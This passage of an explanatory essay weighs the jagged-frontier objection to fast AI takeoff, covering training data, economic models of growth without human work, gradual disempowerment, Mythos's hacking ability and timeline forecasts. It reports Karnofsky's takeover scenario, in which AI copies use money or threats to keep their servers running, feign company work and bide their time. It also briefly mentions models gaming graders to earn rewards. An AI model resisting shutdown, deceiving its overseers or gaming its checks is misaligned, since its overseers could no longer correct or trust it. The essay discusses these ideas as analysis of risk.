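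Companies may also refuse to share their data, since an AI trained on one firm's methods could help its competitors. Forethought notes that AI companies now win business by promising never to train on a customer's data, but expects this to change once the data is worth far more. An AI company could pay more for a firm's data than the firm could earn from it, or train a separate model that works only for that firm. Managers and staff might still refuse, but in a competitive industry their firm could lose business to a rival that agreed. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of the end of an intelligence explosion. This estimate excludes hospitals, schools and governments that face little competition.

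This part of the dispute would be easier to settle if companies tested whether recordings from one workplace improve a model's performance in another, and found out how many firms would sell such recordings. They could begin now, because neither requires fully automated AI research.

### Building practice tasks in bulk

Automated researchers could also make millions of their own training exercises. Greenblatt thinks this already explains much of AI's recent progress. He thinks training exercises are far better than in 2024 mainly because developers have learned which ones to build and have AI do much of the building. He also thinks AI would be nearly as good at AI research with only a quarter as much data from human experts. He adds that many exercises look quite different from the way people use the models, but the skills still carry over.

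This directly challenges the claim that simulated practice can't replace real practice. The evidence for this challenge is strongest in fields where a computer can check the answer, and less clear elsewhere. Greenblatt says it is hard to name any kind of work, even work that is difficult to check, at which AI did not improve a great deal between GPT-4 and Mythos. But developers were buying large amounts of expert data during that period, so the improvement doesn't show what AI could have done without it.

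Patel thinks the data was essential, and pointed out that Google was reportedly paying close to $2 billion for Mechanize. Greenblatt replied that AI companies spend 10 to 20 times as much on computing power as on data. Patel answered that oil is only about 1.5% of the economy, yet the economy would stop without it. An input can be indispensable even if it is a small share of spending, so neither the price of Mechanize nor the ratio of spending on computing power to data shows how much worse the models would be with less expert data.

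People who build the exercises disagree about what limits production. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds exercises for several leading AI companies, told Transformer that there are only so many top experts to hire, such as specialists who try to trick AI with hidden instructions. He warned that anyone who tries to expand too quickly will "just produce slop". Several people told Barber and Denain that experts are easier to find than to manage, and that quality control is the main difficulty. Models often find ways to earn a reward without doing the task, so builders may have to revise a grader many times. Automated researchers could take over much of this checking, but they would need to know what good work looks like, which they would not know in an unfamiliar field.

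Another objection, from a reader of Epoch AI's newsletter, is that by the time AI can do all AI research, companies will probably have spent tens of billions of dollars on exercises for every kind of office work. The easiest gains from them would then be gone, and many more exercises might add little.

Experiments could separate the effect of better data from the effect of better methods. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* calls for one, and Patel is running a version of it with a college student, Jerry Han. They are training some models on 2026 data with the best methods of each year since 2019, and others on each year's data with the best current methods. Greenblatt cautioned that the results will need careful interpretation, because much of the improvement in data comes from better filtering, which automated researchers could do on their own. He would prefer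 to compare a model trained with today's methods and very few human experts with one trained with 2024 methods and a great many. If the model trained with few experts were nearly as good at law or management as today's best models, the case for building practice tasks in bulk would be much stronger.

### How soon, and whether every field matters

In the debate with Patel, Greenblatt said that AI would probably surpass people at everything within a year of fully automating AI research, toward the short end of his range of three months to four years. His median dates are further apart, around 2031 for automated research and 2033 for an AI that beats everyone at any job. The two statements are compatible. Suppose three futures are equally likely. In the first, AI automates research in 2028 but takes five years to master every job. In the other two, it automates research in 2031 and 2035, and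 masters every job six months later. The median dates are then 2031 and 2033, even though the usual delay is six months. The long end of Greenblatt's range is consistent with much of what Reed describes.

Greenblatt also argues that AI wouldn't need to master every field to transform the world. An AI that was superb at research could design chips, robots and factories, and use them to make more of all three, even if it was bad at politics. Patel compared this to arriving in the 18th century with steamships and machine guns, where the visitors' understanding of Parliament would hardly matter. If Greenblatt is right, AI could transform the world even if all of Reed's premises are true.

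But Reed's argument applies to some of that research too. Like drones, factories and robots fail in ways that designers discover only by building them. A chip factory might be the first good test. If an AI that had learned from simulations and other companies' records could get a new production line working with far fewer failed batches than experienced engineers, it would need much less practice than Reed thinks. If it needed about as many failed batches as they do, the speed of the factory would limit how fast it could learn.

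## What AI would change for people without superintelligence

Greenblatt argues that an AI that was superb at research could transform the world while remaining bad at politics. If so, superintelligence may not be the step that matters most to the public. Most people care less about when AI meets a definition than about whether they will be safe, earn a living and have some say in how they are governed. Several writers argue that AI only about as capable as people could threaten all of these.

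### An army of human-level copies

In the 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued that AI could overpower humanity without being any smarter than people. He imagines an AI that can do whatever a person can do from a computer, whereas Bostrom had imagined one whose plans and weapons were far beyond human ones. Because training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, Karnofsky estimates that its developer could use the computing power that trained it to run several hundred million copies for a year. That number is equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money to rent more chips.

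The number of copies depends on how much computing the training takes. If training takes 10³⁰ operations and each copy needs 10¹⁴ a second, the same amount of computing would run about 320 million copies for a year. If training takes only 10²⁷ operations, that amount would run about 320,000. Karnofsky assumed that human-level AI would arrive around 2036 and said that a later date would mean more copies. By the same reasoning, an earlier date could mean far fewer, at least at first. Faster thinking could partly make up for smaller numbers. The 300,000 copies in *AI 2027* think 50 times as fast as people, so they do the work of about 15 million people.

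Karnofsky describes how AIs might stop people from switching the servers off. They could use money or threats to get people to rent buildings for them, or appear to do a company's work while using its servers for their own plans. He expects they would mostly behave well until enough of them could act together, as people do before a revolution. He leaves aside why they would want to rebel.

Copies of one model would also share its weaknesses. In a human army, some people are good at what others do badly, but a hundred million copies of an AI that misjudges people would all misjudge them in similar ways. Morris and colleagues suggest that a very jagged AI may be less likely to escape human control than one with more even abilities, because it would need people to help with the parts of a plan it couldn't carry out itself. It might recruit them, but they could report it. Karnofsky's argument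 therefore requires an AI with few serious gaps, though not one that is better than people.

### Growth without human work

AI could also make people economically unimportant without any conflict. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, models an economy in which AI can do all valuable work, given enough computing power. He distinguishes this from superintelligence, which he describes as AI that improves itself until it is far more intelligent than people. For each kind of work in his model:

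amount done = human labor + (computing power / α)

Here α is the computing power needed to replace one unit of human labor. Because an AI's abilities are uneven, α varies between tasks, and might be very small for bookkeeping and very large for therapy.

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing unless people or machines do more of it, or its value rises without limit. Producing energy and advancing science may be examples. Other work is supplementary, which means the economy can grow indefinitely without more of it. He suggests crafts and hospitality as examples.

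Suppose AI runs the power stations and people do all the repairs. As chips become more plentiful, the stations could expand, but the shortage of repairs would hold them back. At some point it pays to use some of the chips for repairs, even if AI is inefficient at them. The same is true of every bottleneck, so AI eventually works on all of them. An hour of human work is then worth only the computing power it saves. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, total output is:

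Y = A(Q + H)

*Q* is computing power, *H* is all human labor measured by the computing power that would replace it, and *A* is a constant. Labor's share of income is H / (Q + H). If *H* is 100, for example:

| Computing power (Q) | Labor's share of income | Total wages | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 100A | 200A |
| 900 | 10% | 100A | 1,000A |
| 9,900 | 1% | 100A | 10,000A |

In the last row, output would fall by only 1% if everyone stopped working, which explains the paper's title.

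Total wages in this model never fall below their level before AI. If they did, workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. This reasoning fails if workers also need land or energy that AI companies would pay more for. Restrepo acknowledges this but expects AI to increase the supply of such resources. Some workers can still lose even if total wages don't fall. If chips are plentiful and AI advances unevenly, gaining new abilities one at a time, people who do the last bottleneck tasks earn a large premium until AI learns those tasks too, and then their wages drop suddenly.

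Growth in the model can be very fast without an intelligence explosion. When AI also does all the science, output eventually grows (1 + 1/β) times as fast as computing power, where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 2 and computing power grows by 20% a year, the economy grows by about 30% a year and doubles in less than three years.

These long-run results assume that computing power grows without limit and that AI can do every bottleneck task given enough of it. If no amount of computing power could handle one of those tasks, people would still limit growth, as they do in research under Amdahl's law. Fortune (2026) reported that Restrepo expects most human work never to be automated because it isn't important enough. The paper raises this only as a possibility, and in it AI does all the essential work either way.

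### A gradual loss of influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and companies have served people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Workers can strike, and a government that needs their taxes has a reason to listen to them. If the economy no longer needed their work, a government funded mainly by taxes from AI companies would have much less reason to listen. People would also lose influence as consumers, because most of them get their money from work. In the United States, pay for labor has been about 60% of the economy for more than a century.

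All of this could happen without any AI planning it and without a sudden jump in ability. A company that lets AI make its decisions may outcompete one that waits for human approval. Students may stop learning skills that they expect AI to have soon, which would make employers more dependent on AI. The economy could boom throughout. In the milder version of the scenario, people get richer but control less and less of what the economy does. In the harsher version, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities. Restrepo's reassurance about wages would fail in that case.

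The scenario still assumes very capable AI, since Kulveit and colleagues expect machines to outcompete people in almost every role in society. But AI can compete on price. An AI lawyer that was slightly worse than a human lawyer could take most of the work if it cost a hundredth as much. AI could displace people almost everywhere without meeting any usual definition of superintelligence.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) argues that this scenario underestimates how much people would resist. He says Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the problem but neglect feedback that could slow or reverse it, such as organized opposition. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Who is right may depend on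 timing. A general strike is a serious threat while workers produce half of output, but in the last row of Restrepo's example it would reduce output by 1%.

Jedlička also argues that the mere expectation of very advanced AI could cause social upheaval, just as a rumor that a bank is failing can make its customers withdraw their money and cause it to fail. If so, some of the largest effects of superintelligence could come before anyone builds it, even if nobody ever does.

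### What one sharp strength can do

An AI may not need such broad abilities to have large effects. Morris and colleagues think that very jagged AI with the right strengths could transform society long before its weakest skills reach human level. They think it would probably need at least some memory and planning ability, because brilliant mathematical reasoning wouldn't have much effect by itself. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, doubts that Anthropic's model is generally intelligent but writes that "AI doesn’t need to be AGI to cause harm".

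Hacking is the best example so far. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organizations, so they could find and fix flaws in important software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. Another was in video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. Mowshowitz concluded in *Claude Mythos #3* that AI's hacking ability had crossed a dangerous threshold, while its other abilities did not seem similarly alarming.

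Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding software flaws from working out how to exploit them. On an index of about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. In May, 21 major organizations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, so the organizations were also searching much harder. Mythos found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already checked, and raised four false alarms.

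*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, reported a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Tom Quinn of the news site Digit notes that the institute could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

AI quickly had a large effect on security work. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published software vulnerabilities by November 13, 2026. Another count was 97,664, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the increase to people searching with AI. The firm credited only 442 of the flaws, less than half a percent, to Anthropic, so the increase didn't depend on one company's restricted model.

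Publishing a flaw often leads to its repair, and VulnCheck found that the share of flaws attackers exploit had stayed at about 1.4%. But if the total doubles while the share stays constant, the number of exploited flaws doubles too. Greig (2026), reporting on a Google study for The Record, gives 141 exploited flaws for the first eight months of 2026 and 127 for all of 2025, a rise from about 11 a month to 18. VulnCheck's 1.4% would imply about 1,400 for the year to mid-November, so the two organizations must count exploitation very differently, but both sets of figures suggest that it increased. Hacking shows that a single strength can change a whole field within a year, though its effects so far have been much smaller than the transformation of society that Morris and colleagues have in mind.

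### What superintelligence would add

The main reason to think that superintelligence would still be decisive is that people would get no chance to correct their mistakes, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. When a rocket explodes, engineers normally find the cause and build a better one. But researchers can safely test ways of controlling AI only on systems too weak to defeat humanity. The same methods must then work the first time on a system that is strong enough, because if they failed, nobody would be left to try again.

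The chance of recovering from a loss of control matters a great deal. Suppose people have a 10% chance of seriously losing control of AI in any given year. If they can recover nine times out of ten, they have about a 90% chance of avoiding a permanent loss of control over ten years. If they can never recover, the chance is only 35%.

People would have some ways to resist human-level AI. The AIs in Karnofsky's scenario need human allies, safe servers and time to prepare, and each of these needs gives people a chance to stop them or negotiate. Bargains usually last because each side can still help or harm the other. A superintelligent AI might need nothing from people and could anticipate whatever they tried. Someone who thinks people could contain or bargain with human-level AI therefore has a strong reason to care whether AI becomes superintelligent.

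But people could lose the ability to recover even without superintelligence. Karnofsky would prefer a compromise with AIs but doesn't expect one if they can simply win, and enough human-level copies might be able to. Kulveit and colleagues think that a gradual loss of influence could also become effectively irreversible, since people would have less to bargain with every year. Even in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, the crucial threshold is the ability to defeat humanity, which AI might reach before superintelligence. Superintelligence would make people's defeat more certain and leave them less time to prevent it.

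### Whether adoption sets the pace

Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI of any ability, even superintelligence, would have sudden effects. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between inventing an AI method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organizations to adopt them. They expect adoption to take decades, even if AI improves quickly. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes have serious consequences, as in medicine.

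One reply is that companies would not need to redesign their work around a sufficiently capable AI. It would be a "drop-in remote worker" that joined calls, read documents and did whatever else a human remote employee does. Toner gives this as an example of assuming that jaggedness will disappear, and she suspects that other kinds of AI will already have transformed a great deal by the time such a worker exists. She expects organizations that are good at changing how they work to have the advantage, particularly new ones without old procedures to protect. Existing companies could then adopt AI as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor predict while faster competitors took their customers.

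Less cautious organizations can also deploy AI faster. In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI updated its chatbot Grok, which then began calling itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. The company took it down briefly, and people went on asking it factual questions once it was back. The episode is weak evidence of how hospitals will behave, but it shows that a company can release a badly tested AI to millions of people in a day.

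Attackers have even less reason to wait. Google's researchers think hackers may be using AI to study new security updates and then attack systems whose owners haven't installed them yet. If so, slow adoption makes the problem worse, because a hospital that needs three months to test an update remains exposed for those three months. Still, some evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Even after AI became much better at hacking, most published flaws went unused.

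Morris and colleagues suggest another way change could be sudden. An AI with few weak spots might have little effect on employment until it became cheaper than people, and then replace them quickly. The threshold would be cost rather than ability, as with the AI accountant that costs $10,000 an hour. Employers' habits and contracts would still cause some delay.

### People who cover for AI

Toner tentatively expects that if AI remains uneven, people will keep a role by covering for its weaknesses. She therefore wants designers to pay more attention to how people work with AI and how they decide when to trust it. Morris and colleagues also expect very jagged AI to complement workers more than it replaces them, because human skills are most valuable where the AI is weak.

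This role can end before the weakness disappears. Suppose an AI makes a $10,000 mistake in 2% of the contracts it drafts, and a lawyer who reviews them catches half of these mistakes. The review saves an average of $100 per contract, so it is worth paying for if it costs less than that. If the AI's error rate falls to 0.2%, the review saves only $10. The firm may then stop paying for it, even though the AI still makes mistakes and the lawyer still catches half of them. The lawyer can also introduce mistakes by overruling the AI when it is right. If this caused a $10,000 mistake in 1% of contracts, it would cancel out the original $100 saving.

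A lasting role for people doesn't guarantee many jobs. If AI does 95% of the work in an office and people do the rest, the office needs only a twentieth as many people for the same output. Employment would stay level only if demand grew 20-fold or the staff found other useful work. Competition could eliminate even the remaining jobs. A bank that waits an hour for someone to approve each trade may lose business to one that lets AI decide immediately, even if the slower bank makes fewer mistakes.

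Some roles depend on people's preference for a human rather than on AI's weaknesses. Restrepo suggests that hospitality and live performance may remain human work, partly because replacing the human element would take so much computing power. Such work could provide income and a sense of purpose, but it would give people little bargaining power, since the economy could keep growing without it.

People in authority may keep their jobs longest, because laws and voters can require a human to make the final decision. Toner expects many of them to rely increasingly on AI for advice, and wonders whether this will systematically change their decisions. Ministers who approve every recommendation because nobody in their ministry can evaluate it have already lost most of their influence, even if the AI is far from superintelligent.

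## How forecasters weigh unevenness against fast takeoff

Anyone who forecasts superintelligence has to estimate how long AI's weakest relevant skill will lag behind its strongest. If forecasters expect a short lag, they will predict that AI automates AI research soon after coding and reaches superintelligence soon after that. Those who expect a long lag can agree on when AI will automate coding and still put superintelligence decades later.

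### The AI Futures forecasts, December 2025 to August 2026

The AI Futures forecasters allow for unevenness by treating coding and research taste as separate skills, so in their simulation AI can master coding years before it can choose good experiments. But for all other work, they convert research ability into general ability using a rule they call "very rough".

In December 2025, with Lifland's inputs, the simulation gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would arrive less than a year after the Automated Coder milestone and a 43% chance that it would arrive less than three years after. Lifland's own forecasts were 30% and 60%. He raised the numbers mainly because the simulation leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips and with the rest of the economy. He raised the three-year figure more because that help would matter most in futures where better research taste could not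 sustain an intelligence explosion by itself.

In the simulation, takeoffs also tend to be faster when AI surpasses human coders early. Research accelerated at least as explosively as in the calculations behind *AI 2027* in 17% of all runs, but in 35% of the runs where AI surpassed human coders in 2027. This is partly because the forecasters assumed that AI's research taste probably improves quickly if its coding does. Someone who expects jaggedness to last would dispute this assumption, since coding may be improving quickly only because it is so easy to check. Kokotajlo doubted that earlier automation of coding means a faster takeoff, because companies will have far more chips if it happens late, and the takeoff could then be extremely fast.

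By April 2026 both men had shortened their timelines. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New METR results had persuaded them that time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. Kokotajlo had also required an Automated Coder to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three years, but he lowered this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the milestone about six months closer.

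Nearly all of this evidence concerned coding, but the forecasters' medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI also moved about a year and a half earlier, which left the interval between the two milestones roughly unchanged. If AI is improving faster at coding than at other skills, an acceleration in coding progress should lengthen that interval.

In August the forecasters changed their method, but their dates moved only slightly. They had come to distrust time horizons, because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have or whether any finite horizon is enough. AI Futures Project reports that the new estimates, based on revenue and coding uplift, gave similar dates to the old method. The forecasters also said they were forecasting what would happen if nobody deliberately slowed AI down.

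Brendan Halstead, who made the forecasts with Kokotajlo and Lifland, adjusted his results for obstacles that the simulation might omit. He lowered the simulated chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and the chance of one by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. He also put 25% weight on the possibility that some unknown sequence of steps would make the path from an Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI take at least six months. One of his worries was jaggedness within coding itself. If AI's judgment and trustworthiness improved more slowly than its technical skill, the growth in uplift would slow down.

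### Extrapolating from uplift

The simplest version of the new method needs only three numbers. It assumes that the gain from AI, which is the uplift minus one, doubles at a steady rate:

months to Automated Coder = *d* × log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)]

Here *u* is coding uplift today, *U* is the uplift that corresponds to an Automated Coder, and *d* is the number of months in which the gain doubles. Kokotajlo's median inputs in August were 2x, 20x and 5 months. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Changing one input at a time gives these dates:

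| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Months | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Gain doubles every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Gain doubles every 10 months | 42 | Early 2030 |
| Uplift today is 4x | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.2x | 33 | May 2029 |
| Automated Coder needs 32x | 25 | September 2028 |

The forecast depends little on the required uplift, which is the method's main advantage over time horizons. It depends most on the doubling time, because the wait is proportional to it. Anthropic's staff surveys imply a doubling time of about two months, but the later survey asked about Mythos Preview, a model well above the company's long-term trend. Correcting for this gives about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought the gain was growing more slowly.

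The extrapolation makes a strong assumption about unevenness. If AI did its share of the coding instantly, a 2x uplift would mean it did half the work, and a 20x uplift would mean it did 95%. For the trend to hold, the share left to people has to fall from 50% to 33%, 20%, 11% and 6% at five-month intervals. If there were a tenth of the work that AI could not learn, uplift would never exceed 10x and the Automated Coder would never arrive, although the trend might look normal for most of the first year.

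The full simulation allows for hard tasks that take much longer to automate than the rest. The share of coding that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve, and the forecasters can give it a long tail, in which AI does most tasks early and the last few only at a much higher level of ability. They set the curve's limit above 100% so that AI eventually does every coding task. They consider a limit of exactly 100% unrealistic because people would then always be better at some important tasks. Assuming that AI will eventually do every task is reasonable for coding, where most results are easy to check, but less so for choosing a research program.

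### The November update

The largest change came three months later, after METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's best estimate was that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The evidence is hard for outsiders to judge because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

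Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4x if the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so it measures how fast AI's strengths are growing much better than how fast its weaknesses are shrinking.

The AI Futures forecasters calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive in the group, had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. They use a slightly weaker definition than before, under which a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones, so people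 could still be useful at some parts of the work. They used several methods to estimate the date:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July to September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the simulated futures with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

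The last method gives the earliest date and is the easiest to doubt. If an event happens that occurred in only 4% of 10,000 simulated futures, the method keeps just those 400. They may be the most accurate, or the event may show that the simulation works badly. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong and reached no firm conclusion. They also note that adding another estimate, a speed-up of only 1.2x in May, gives a later date. The other three methods don't depend on the whole simulation, but they mostly assume that abilities AI still lacks will follow the same trend as its existing ones.

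Lifland and colleagues also give a 35% to 65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028, which would leave very little time for AI's weaker abilities to catch up. Suppose a forecaster gives a Superhuman AI Researcher a 75% chance of arriving in 2027 and broad expert ability a 50% chance of arriving by the end of that year. If automated research has to come first, the forecaster must believe that, once AI automates research in 2027, it has a two-in-three chance of matching the top experts in virtually every other field before the year ends.

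### Objections to the November update

The economist Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings when they came out but later changed his mind about what they imply. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects most to extending conclusions about AI research to other fields. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time usually think, as Reed does, that AI will lack data from fields outside AI research. METR studied only whether AI speeds up AI research, so its findings give them no reason to change their minds. Tadepalli describes the forecast as being about superintelligence, though strictly it concerns Top-Expert-Dominating AI, a lower standard.

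Tadepalli also thinks that AI gets too much credit for the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the main cause, but it didn't rule out faster growth in the computing power used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. Using a formula from Greenblatt, Tadepalli calculates that if experimental computing power grew at twice its usual rate, progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI.

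Some of the highest estimates of AI's contribution rely on informal polls in which Anthropic staff reported speedups of up to 12x by October. Tadepalli had used 7x himself. He later calculated that a company with a 7x uplift should prefer to lose 98% of its researchers rather than its best AI models, and he doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree.

OpenAI asked its own researchers about such trade-offs in *Research acceleration* (2026), which examines where coding agents speed up the company's research and where their performance is still uneven. According to Tadepalli, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its staff to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. He calculates that this corresponds to a 1.3x uplift for labor and about 1.1x for research as a whole.

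If AI made research 1.1 times as fast and extra experiments made it 1.24 times as fast, progress would be about 1.4 times as fast, which is within METR's range but well below its best estimate. But the OpenAI question leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed, so it understates the total benefit of AI, and Tadepalli expects the true speedup from AI to be somewhat higher. This makes his objection to AI's share of the credit uncertain. His objection about other fields would hold even if METR's estimate were right.

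Many others changed their forecasts at the same time. Mowshowitz reports that Patel, who had long stressed how badly AI learns on the job, now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that many skeptics remain.

### Greenblatt's and Kwa's forecasts

Greenblatt expects a longer gap than Lifland between automated coding and broad ability. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he said his dates were close to Lifland's, but that he expected the Automated Coder somewhat sooner and Top-Expert-Dominating AI somewhat later. He added that his views on this were not very stable. Later, in his debate with Patel, he gave medians of about 2031 for automated research and 2033 for an AI that beats everyone at any job.

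Greenblatt's estimates of time horizons show how unevenness can translate into delay. In April he estimated that the horizon on easily checked software tasks was about 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks, and he told readers of Redwood Research that the true ratio could plausibly be well over 100. He thought the horizon on randomly selected tasks from inside AI companies was a half to a third as long as on METR's. The horizon on easily checked tasks would then be 40 to 60 times the horizon on typical company tasks. If both horizons double every four months, AI reaches a given horizon on company tasks about two years later than on easily checked ones. Greenblatt thought the smaller gap, between METR's tasks and company tasks, was not growing quickly.

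Thomas Kwa's METR model, published in February 2026, forecasts that AI research will be 99% automated around 2032. The model represents unevenness as the share of research tasks that AI cannot yet do, which shrinks steadily but never reaches zero. His date therefore isn't directly comparable with one for a Superhuman AI Researcher, which needs no people. He made the forecast nine months before METR's findings about Anthropic.

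Kwa criticized the AI Futures simulation because one parameter, how much easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last, can move its Automated Coder date from 2028 to 2049. The forecasters already knew that this parameter mattered a great deal. In December, Kokotajlo found that if every doubling was equally hard, his date became five years later, 2034. With a doubling time of four months, which fits more recent models, the same assumption gave 2030. Switching to uplift in August made their forecasts depend less on this parameter but more on surveys of how productive people feel.

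### Why two medians don't give the length of a takeoff

Greenblatt's medians of 2031 and 2033 are compatible with a usual wait of only six months, because the two dates can come from different futures. The same two medians can also hide a serious chance of a very long wait. Suppose that three futures are equally likely:

| Future | AI automates research | Wait | Next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
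| A | 2028 | 1 year | 2029 |
| B | 2031 | 10 years | 2041 |
| C | 2032 | 1 year | 2033 |
| **Median** | **2031** | **1 year** | **2033** |

The median dates for human-level AI and superintelligence are two years apart, but the median wait between the two is one year. The average wait is four years, and there is a two-in-three chance that takeoff lasts a year or less. These figures can't be calculated from the two median dates alone.

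The difference matters especially for the jagged frontier objection, because a persistent weakness might cause a very long delay in some futures and none in others. A forecaster who believes this can give a short median wait and still take the objection seriously. Probabilities for different lengths of takeoff, like Lifland's 30% and 60%, show this range of outcomes much better than a pair of dates.

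### Surveys, panels and markets

Larger groups give much later dates than the AI Futures forecasters, though their answers depend heavily on the question. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date by which machines would outperform unaided people at every possible task was 2047, while the median date by which every human occupation could be fully automated was 2116. Jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that is better at every task should be able to do every job, and the two dates should be close together. Because they are 69 years apart, either date could mislead if quoted alone. The researchers may have thought of test-like problems when they read "task" and of everything a nurse or manager does when they read "occupation". If so, the gap reflects how much harder whole jobs seemed to them than the component tasks.

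Researchers also gave different answers when asked for the probability of an event by a certain year than when asked for the year by which it would reach a certain probability. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the questions about tasks and occupations. In this analysis, the median expert gives a 20% chance that AI could automate all of them by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, but a quarter of the experts put the chance by 2048 at 1% or less. These answers predate most of the progress that led other forecasters to change their dates.

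The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys experts, the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) over three years. It had a different problem with wording. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reported a figure of 23% from its experts for a scenario of rapid progress by 2030. Readers took this as the probability of the scenario, but the question had asked panelists to predict what share of fellow panelists would later choose it as the best description of events. A panelist who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of the panel to call it rapid, would have answered 23%. The institute corrected its account after critics pointed this out.

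Prediction platforms gave earlier dates. In December 2025, combined forecasts from Metaculus and Manifold put the chance of general AI by 2030 at 50%. Such forecasts adjust quickly to news, but they combine questions that define general AI differently. An AI with very uneven abilities could meet some definitions years before others.

Opinion has also fluctuated much more than AI progress has. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines?* describes how OpenAI's first reasoning models made forecasts of short timelines popular in late 2024 and early 2025. Skepticism followed later in 2025, but in early 2026 many experts suddenly predicted that an intelligence explosion was imminent. Throughout this period, AI became a little more useful every month.

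### The forecasters' record

Most recent forecasts have underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did better. Only the leaders of AI companies were generally too optimistic, and only slightly. Developments they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen.

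Todd's forecasts were among the more aggressive. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% in September. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, and AI scored 53% a year early. Most forecasters expected AI to have a time horizon of three hours, at 80% reliability, by the end of 2026, but it reached that level in April.

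The researchers who answered a December 2024 survey made the largest error. Their median date for AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI released an AI's solution to such a problem in September 2026. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027, because he expected finding new ideas to be much harder than solving difficult problems with known answers. The jagged frontier objection often relies on the same expectation, which proved wrong in mathematics.

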